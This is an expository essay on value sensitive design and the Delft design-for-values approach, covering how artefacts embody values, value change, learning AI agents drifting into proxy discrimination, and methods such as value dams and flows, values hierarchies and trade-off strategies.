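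Klenk's account handles unintended harm better, because the recommender and the scoring program could both embody something bad through what they enable people to do. But almost everything enables people to do something terrible. Klenk mentions a comic film about a man who takes years to murder his victim with a spoon. To avoid concluding that spoons embody something bad, he would ask how many people gain the ability, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are. He concedes, however, that nobody is likely to define "normal" without making value judgements, so two evaluators could still disagree about an unfamiliar product.

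Van de Poel answers the objection about change by treating an artefact as a physical object together with a "use plan", which describes how to use it. On this view, people who work out a new use and teach it to others have redesigned the artefact, even if they change none of its parts. A cassette player can therefore acquire a new value. However, this makes Klenk's other objection harder to answer, because an evaluator now has to know the intentions of users as well as those of the original designers.

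Tollon sides with Klenk but thinks that he neglects the people who perceive affordances. A forest path may be just a way out to one walker but mean more to another, for whom it is the way home. Affordances also differ in force, or how strongly they push people towards an action. Tollon cites the British switch to pension plans that enrolled workers unless they opted out, which led to a 37% increase in participation among eligible private-sector workers. Workers could save for retirement under either arrangement, but the new one pushed them much harder to do so. If it includes force, Klenk's account can explain why a browser's default settings matter even when every user is free to change them.

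Klenk does not claim to have refuted the Delft account, and allows that intentions and affordances might both give artefacts value. Affordances are the more useful guide for someone who has to judge a finished product without access to its makers. Intentions matter more for judging whether the makers did their job responsibly.

### How far Seattle and Delft still disagree

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Friedman and Hendry write that values "can be embodied, at least to some extent" in a technology's features, and van de Poel grants that realised values depend on use. A Delft designer could say that an online version of the flyer would embody access to services but fail to embody safety. A Seattle designer would say that it was better suited to access than the paper version and worse suited to safety, but both would have the same reason to hesitate before publishing it.

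The remaining disagreement is mainly about intention. Suppose engineers blur the office video to save bandwidth, without considering privacy. The picture is as suitable for privacy as it would be if they had blurred it for that purpose, and VSD is concerned with suitability. For van de Poel and Kroes, the system does not embody privacy until somebody designs or redesigns it with privacy in mind. On this point, VSD is closer to Klenk's view than to that of his Delft colleagues.

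Some researchers trained at the Seattle lab go further and deny that values are embedded in technology at all. They hold that values enter only when people use it. This view conflicts with both Friedman and Hendry's wording and Delft's. In practice, it would lead them to rely more on studying people using the product and less on inspecting it beforehand.

### What can change after release

Even a successful design may not stay successful, because a technology can change how people live and what they care about. Tollon gives the example of the microwave oven. Manufacturers first marketed it to men, and shops displayed it beside video recorders, but it later sold as an ordinary kitchen appliance. It made frozen meals for one quick and easy to prepare, so eating alone became more attractive.

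Van de Poel distinguishes five ways in which values themselves can change:

1. A new value emerges, as environmental sustainability did in the twentieth century.
2. An existing value becomes relevant to a technology. Privacy hardly mattered for electricity meters until they could record when a household was at home.
3. People change their priorities among values, for example by putting security ahead of privacy after an attack.
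4. People come to understand a value differently. Tollon suggests that military drones have had this effect on courage. A soldier on the battlefield needs physical courage as well as moral courage, whereas a remote pilot can bravely refuse an immoral order without being in bodily danger.
5. People translate the same value into new norms and technical requirements, as when safety comes to require airbags as well as seat belts.

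A dike built only for safety may disappoint a later generation that also cares about the wildlife behind it, even though it still embodies the value its engineers intended. Van de Poel recommends designing technologies that people can alter, use in new ways, or keep using unaltered when values change.

### AI systems that change themselves

A product that uses artificial intelligence may also change without anyone redesigning it. In 2020, Van de Poel extended his account to AI, treating an AI system as a combination of five building blocks. The table applies them to the housing site.

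| Building block | Example on the housing site | Can it embody values? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical artefacts | The web pages and servers | Yes |
| Human agents | Landlords, tenants and staff | No, people have values and can embed them in other things |
| Institutions | A rule that landlords must not ask about race, with a penalty for breaking it | Yes |
| Artificial agents | A program that ranks applicants and learns from landlords' choices | Yes, but it can lose them |
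| Technical norms | Code that stops the program from using data on race | Yes |

The whole system embodies a value if it serves that value because of the components people designed for it. This can be true even if some components don't embody the value and some landlords don't share it. The owners of an unfair site might therefore be able to make it fair by changing a rule or some code, without rebuilding everything.

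Van de Poel's main warning is that artificial agents adapt, and so can "disembody" a value that their designers successfully put in. Suppose the ranking program starts out fair, then learns that landlords reply more often to applicants from certain districts. If it moves those applicants up the list, and the districts differ in their racial make-up, it may discriminate by race without using data on race.

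Van de Poel suggests paying more attention to the technical norms that regulate such agents, and perhaps making some of those norms impossible for the system to alter. That would help only where the designers had foreseen the problem. In the example, the site becomes unfair even though the ban on racial data stays in force throughout. He therefore also wants people to monitor what the system does and keep redesigning it, although designers still lack good methods for checking which values a system embodies.

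Van de Poel also considers agents that can represent values and reason about them. Such agents might work out how to respect a value in a situation their designers never imagined. But those that learn their values from their surroundings embody none at first, and may pick up bad ones. He was writing before chatbots that discuss ethics in ordinary language came into wide use, and these chatbots fall between his categories. Developers train them on vast amounts of other people's text, then train them further to behave in particular ways. If that further training makes a chatbot more honest, honesty meets the three conditions. A prejudice that the chatbot absorbed from the text does not meet them, however often it affects the answers, so the gap that bias exposed in his account is wider for AI.

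Unalterable norms also conflict with van de Poel's advice on value change. They stop a system from drifting away from a value, but they also lock in one generation's understanding of that value. If people later decide that fairness requires checking outcomes by race, the site's owners will have to remove the code that keeps the program from using data on race.

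## How each approach turns values into design decisions

Engineers who have agreed that a product should respect privacy or justice still have to choose its features. VSD's best-known tool for doing this starts from stakeholders' reactions to particular features, whereas Delft's starts from the value and derives measurable requirements from it. The Values at Play team looks for values while it builds and tests a game.

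### Value dams and flows

CodeCOOP was a system for sharing code and answering questions inside a large software company. Jessica Miller, Friedman and their colleagues, who described the project in 2007, faced what VSD calls a value tension. Programmers may gain a reputation for expertise by posting good answers, but may lose it by asking silly questions in public. Anonymous posting would protect the person asking, but colleagues might not trust an anonymous reply.

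The team's solution was a method called value dams and flows:

1. Ask stakeholders about specific features. Friedman and Hendry found it less useful to have people balance two values in the abstract, for example by setting a slider between reputation and trust. The CodeCOOP team asked about particular features and how they affected particular values. One such question is how strongly, on a scale from 1 to 5, people agree that they would be less inclined to trust an anonymous reply.
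2. Remove every feature that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose. These are the value dams.
3. Among the remaining features, give priority to those that many stakeholders like. These are the value flows.

Suppose 60 of 100 programmers would like a public ranking of contributors and nine strongly object. A majority vote would include the ranking, but the dams and flows method would probably exclude it, because a few determined opponents can stop a workplace tool from catching on. As a rule of thumb, researchers have used a threshold of roughly 7 to 10% strongly objecting. The CodeCOOP team also applied the method to company policy, such as whether contributions should count in annual performance reviews.

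A project on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators needed a different version of the method. Some of these devices have wireless security flaws. A password known only to the patient's doctor would keep attackers out, but it would also keep out ambulance crews after a car accident. In a study that Friedman and Hendry include in their book, Tamara Denning and colleagues presented 13 patients with eight possible security systems, including a password on a bracelet and a password tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. Each patient was almost 8% of the group, so a 7% threshold would have let any one of them veto a system. The researchers instead started with the least offensive system, then kept adding whichever one appealed to the most patients who did not yet have a system they liked, until everyone had at least one. This works for implants because patients can use different systems,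 whereas the programmers all had to share one CodeCOOP.

Dams and flows measure social acceptance, not moral acceptability. On the housing site, a race filter would be a dam if the survey included enough tenants who strongly opposed it, but it might be a flow in a survey of landlords alone. The method can also remove a good feature. If 10% of those surveyed were landlords who strongly objected to a check for discrimination, the check would become a dam. A VSD team would therefore have to decide before the survey which features respondents cannot veto.

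### The values hierarchy

Van de Poel's values hierarchy has three basic levels, each of which designers can subdivide. Values are at the top, norms for respecting them in a particular context are in the middle, and design requirements are at the bottom. One branch of van de Poel's example, a hierarchy for biofuel, runs as follows:

- **Value:** sustainability
- **More specific value:** justice among people alive today
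- **Norm:** avoid raising food prices
- **Design requirement:** make the fuel from something people cannot eat

The designers can also read the branch upwards by asking of each item, "For the sake of what?" The fuel should come from an inedible source for the sake of stable food prices, and stable prices matter for the sake of justice towards people who are poor now. Designers can use this question to find the values behind an existing list of requirements, even if nobody wrote those values down, and to spot requirements that serve no value.

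Moving down the hierarchy from values to requirements is harder, because a value does not logically imply one set of requirements. Van de Poel asks whether meeting the requirements would count as respecting the value. Making the fuel from an inedible crop would not be enough, since farmers might grow the crop on land that used to produce food, and food prices could still rise. His hierarchy therefore includes a second requirement under the same norm, that the fuel must not compete with food for farmland and other inputs.

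Van de Poel also uses the example of housing for hens. Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes a lecture in which he translated the value of animal welfare into the norm of enough living space, and that norm into a requirement of at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen. An inspector can measure that area, but it is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and someone who cares about hens might deny that it amounts to welfare. When an audience member asked whether designers should be making battery cages at all, Van de Poel agreed that the question was morally important but said that his approach did not cover it.

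The write-up of the lecture also proposes a fourth level, between values and norms, for what the designers take a value to mean. In Van de Poel's example of a health app, the design depends on what privacy means. If it means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what, and a database that records their decisions. If it means "contextual integrity", as in Nissenbaum's account, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A doctor may then see medical data that an employer may not, and the designers have to establish those norms before they build the app.

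A hierarchy can also help people see where they disagree. Stakeholders may dispute whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means or what it requires in this case. Two people arguing over the hen house might agree on what welfare means and differ only about how much floor space it requires, which they could settle by studying hens. If one thinks welfare means freedom to behave naturally and the other thinks it means absence of disease, measurements alone will not resolve the dispute.

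### Discovery, implementation and verification

The Values at Play method came out of work on RAPUNSEL, an online game designed to teach middle-school girls to program in Java. Players wrote code to make their characters dance. In *New Design Methods for Activist Gaming*, Flanagan, Howe and Nissenbaum (2005) divide the work into discovery, translation and verification. They later renamed the second step implementation. A design team repeats all three steps, since building a feature may reveal values that nobody had considered.

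In **discovery**, designers list the relevant values by looking at four sources:

- The project's definition. RAPUNSEL's funding proposal promised to address gender inequity.
- Particular features. The team had to choose a reward system, and decided to reinforce cooperation.
- The designers themselves. They introduced diversity, which led them to combine different goals, such as competition and social recognition, for different kinds of player.
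- The users. Girls served as "design partners", and the team found that watching them use prototypes was essential, because what people say in focus groups does not always match what they do.

In **implementation**, the team turns each value into a feature. To support cooperation, RAPUNSEL's designers gave players notebooks for carrying pieces of code around the game and sharing them. The notebooks didn't give players a reason to share, so the designers also changed the scoring. A player earned several points whenever someone else looked at her code and many more when someone used it.

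The team found that some conflicts between values came from the constraints of a particular design, not from the values themselves, and tried to "dissolve" these by redesigning. The scoring rule can be read as an example, since a competitive player has to write code worth sharing to win. Other conflicts required a trade-off, in which the people involved compromised or agreed on which value mattered more. One debate was whether characters should have sexualised or neutral bodies. If many of the girls had preferred glamorous dancers, respecting their choice would have conflicted with the aim of challenging stereotypes about women. Offering both kinds of body would dissolve the conflict only if the designers were willing to have sexualised characters in the game.

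**Verification** means checking whether the game serves the intended values. Flanagan and colleagues suggest prototypes, interviews, surveys and ordinary software tests, and say the team must also check that new features have not undone earlier decisions about values. Some values are easier to verify than others. Researchers could log shared code to see whether players cooperate, although players might share code only for the points. To find out whether RAPUNSEL reduced gender inequity in computing, researchers would have to follow the girls for years and compare them with others who had never played.

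### Privacy against explainability

The RAPUNSEL team chose between dissolving a value conflict and trading the values off. Van de Poel teaches a fuller list of such options, which he illustrates with NarxCare, software that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids. One patient, Kathryn, was refused opioids because of a high score, which probably resulted from medicine she had obtained for her pets. A system that could explain its scores might have exposed the mistake. But more explanation may intrude on privacy, for instance if it reveals data about other patients.

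In the first strategy, **calculation**, designers score each option on each value, multiply the scores by weights and add up the results. Van de Poel gives privacy a weight of 3 and explainability a weight of 2. Option A scores 5 for privacy and 1 for explainability, and is chosen because its total, 3 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 17, is the highest. In the second strategy, **satisficing**, designers set a minimum for each value and accept any option that meets them all. Only the first row of results in the table is van de Poel's. The other two rows use his scores but change the rule.

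| Rule | A (privacy 5, explainability 1) | B (3, 3) | C (2, 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 3 and 2 | 17 | 15 | 16 | A |
| Equal weights of 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 | C |
| At least 3 on each value | Fails | Passes | Fails | B |

Each rule selects a different design, so choosing between adding up scores and setting minimums is a value judgement. A beats C only if privacy's weight is more than a third greater than explainability's, a ratio probably too precise for anyone to defend. B, the balanced option, can never have the highest weighted total, because it beats A only if explainability has the larger weight and beats C only if privacy has more than twice explainability's weight. The original weights select the option that explains the least, which would have been of little use to Kathryn.

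Van de Poel warns that calculation is not necessarily more objective than other methods, because the result depends on the measurement scale and other arbitrary choices. Privacy and explainability may also have no common scale. Satisficing avoids adding the two together, but somebody has to set the minimums, though the law may provide some. With van de Poel's scores, a minimum of 4 on both values would rule out every option, and a minimum of 2 would leave both B and C. Even when only one option remains, the designers may have stopped too early, since a better design might be possible.

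**Respecification** means reconsidering what the values require. Privacy conflicts with explainability if it means that the system may collect no personal information, but the conflict may disappear if privacy means that patients must consent to the use of their data. Explainability can also mean several things, and designers have to ask who needs the explanation. Kathryn might have needed only a list of the prescriptions that had raised her own score, which would have revealed nothing about anyone else. For guidance on which new meanings are legitimate, Van de Poel suggests going back to the deeper values that privacy and explainability may share, such as avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy.

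Designers risk weakening a value until it no longer constrains the design. For example, a patient in severe pain may agree to any use of her data if refusing means going without treatment. Her agreement would formally satisfy a consent requirement but give her little control.

**Innovation** means inventing an option that does well on both values. Recording pets' prescriptions separately from their owners' might have prevented Kathryn's problem with no loss of privacy. Such an option may not exist, however, and van de Poel notes that searching for one can end in a "technological fix". Better records would correct this error but would not settle whether a risk score should influence pain treatment at all.

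He thinks no single strategy is best in every situation. A sensible order would be to try respecification and innovation first, because they may remove the conflict, and to set minimums before calculating anything, so that a high score on one value cannot offset a serious failure on another.

### Borrowed tools

These methods are compatible, and the groups have adopted some of one another's. Van de Poel recommends dams and flows for conflicts between stakeholders rather than between values, and includes the method in his teaching slides. *Human Connection as the Design Goal*, a Delft master's thesis (Verwijs, 2026), uses VSD to study reputation and recognition on collaborative platforms, a subject close to CodeCOOP's.

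Borrowing has gone the other way too. The values hierarchy is now one of the 22 methods that the VSD Lab lists for the second edition of Friedman and Hendry's book. The other four new methods come from the lab's own work, and Value Sensitive Design Lab's *All publications, sorted by year* dates them to between 2013 and 2018:

- Data statements describe the language data that researchers use to build software, so that others can judge where bias might arise.
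- Diverse Voices is a procedure for improving technology policy documents with the help of under-represented groups.
- Metaphor Cards help designers to generate ideas through metaphors.
- Security Cards help them to think of threats to a system's security.

Most of VSD's earlier methods help designers discover values or learn how people feel about a product. The hierarchy adds a way to derive possible features from a value. A team could then use dams and flows to find out which of those features people would tolerate. If a dam ruled out a feature that justice required, the team could at least see which value it was about to give up.

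### Evidence that the methods work

Janet Davis compared CodeCOOP with BlueReach, another system for sharing knowledge within an organisation. BlueReach's designers, who specialised in persuasive technology, saw reputation only as an incentive and expected people to share what they knew in order to look good. The launch was disappointing, and researchers found only afterwards that people had stayed away for fear of damaging their reputations. The CodeCOOP team had considered this danger before building anything, and its launch apparently went well.

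The comparison gives a believable account of how VSD could help, but two cases prove very little. The systems had different designers and users, and either difference might explain the results. Ordinary interviews with future users might also have uncovered the fear of looking foolish, without any theory of values. Davis was also not a neutral judge, having trained with VSD's founders.

Other studies support a narrower claim, that asking people can correct designers' assumptions. *'Today' Messages* reports a six-week study of six small work groups whose members sent one another short daily emails about their work. The researchers used VSD to examine the effects on privacy, accountability and trust, and were surprised to find no significant concerns about privacy or accountability. Friedman and Hendry report a similar surprise from interviews with nine teenagers and their parents about phones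 that would report on the teenagers' activities. The researchers expected the teenagers to want to share less than their parents asked for. In fact they mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the teenagers tended to be willing to share more than their parents wanted. These families had volunteered and probably got on well, so the result may not hold for families in conflict.

Van de Poel wrote in 2024 that there seem to be few good examples of projects in which designers dealt with several values from start to finish and someone then systematically evaluated the outcome. Researchers have concentrated on the early stages, such as identifying values and resolving conflicts, and paid less attention to how engineers build the product and how people use it. Cociancig and Heuer's 37 studies of VSD in artificial intelligence show that researchers are applying the approach to new technology, but the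 number of applications is not evidence of how well it works.

Designers still cannot check well which values a design embodies. Van de Poel suggests testing prototypes, both in proper use and in ways the designers did not plan. But such a test needs a measure of the value, and any measure raises the same doubt as the floor space for hens. Lasting effects are even harder to test. More efficient light bulbs saved less energy than expected because buyers installed more lamps, which a laboratory test of a single bulb would not have revealed. Van de Poel therefore prefers "design for privacy" to "privacy by design", since the second name suggests that design alone can guarantee privacy.

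Friedman and colleagues use the motto "progress, not perfection" to discourage designers from giving up because they cannot satisfy every value. This is reasonable, but a design team still needs a way to tell whether it has made progress. Any serious evaluation of a method would need to include failures, because published successes alone cannot show how often the method fails. Davis could make her comparison only because researchers had published what went wrong with BlueReach.
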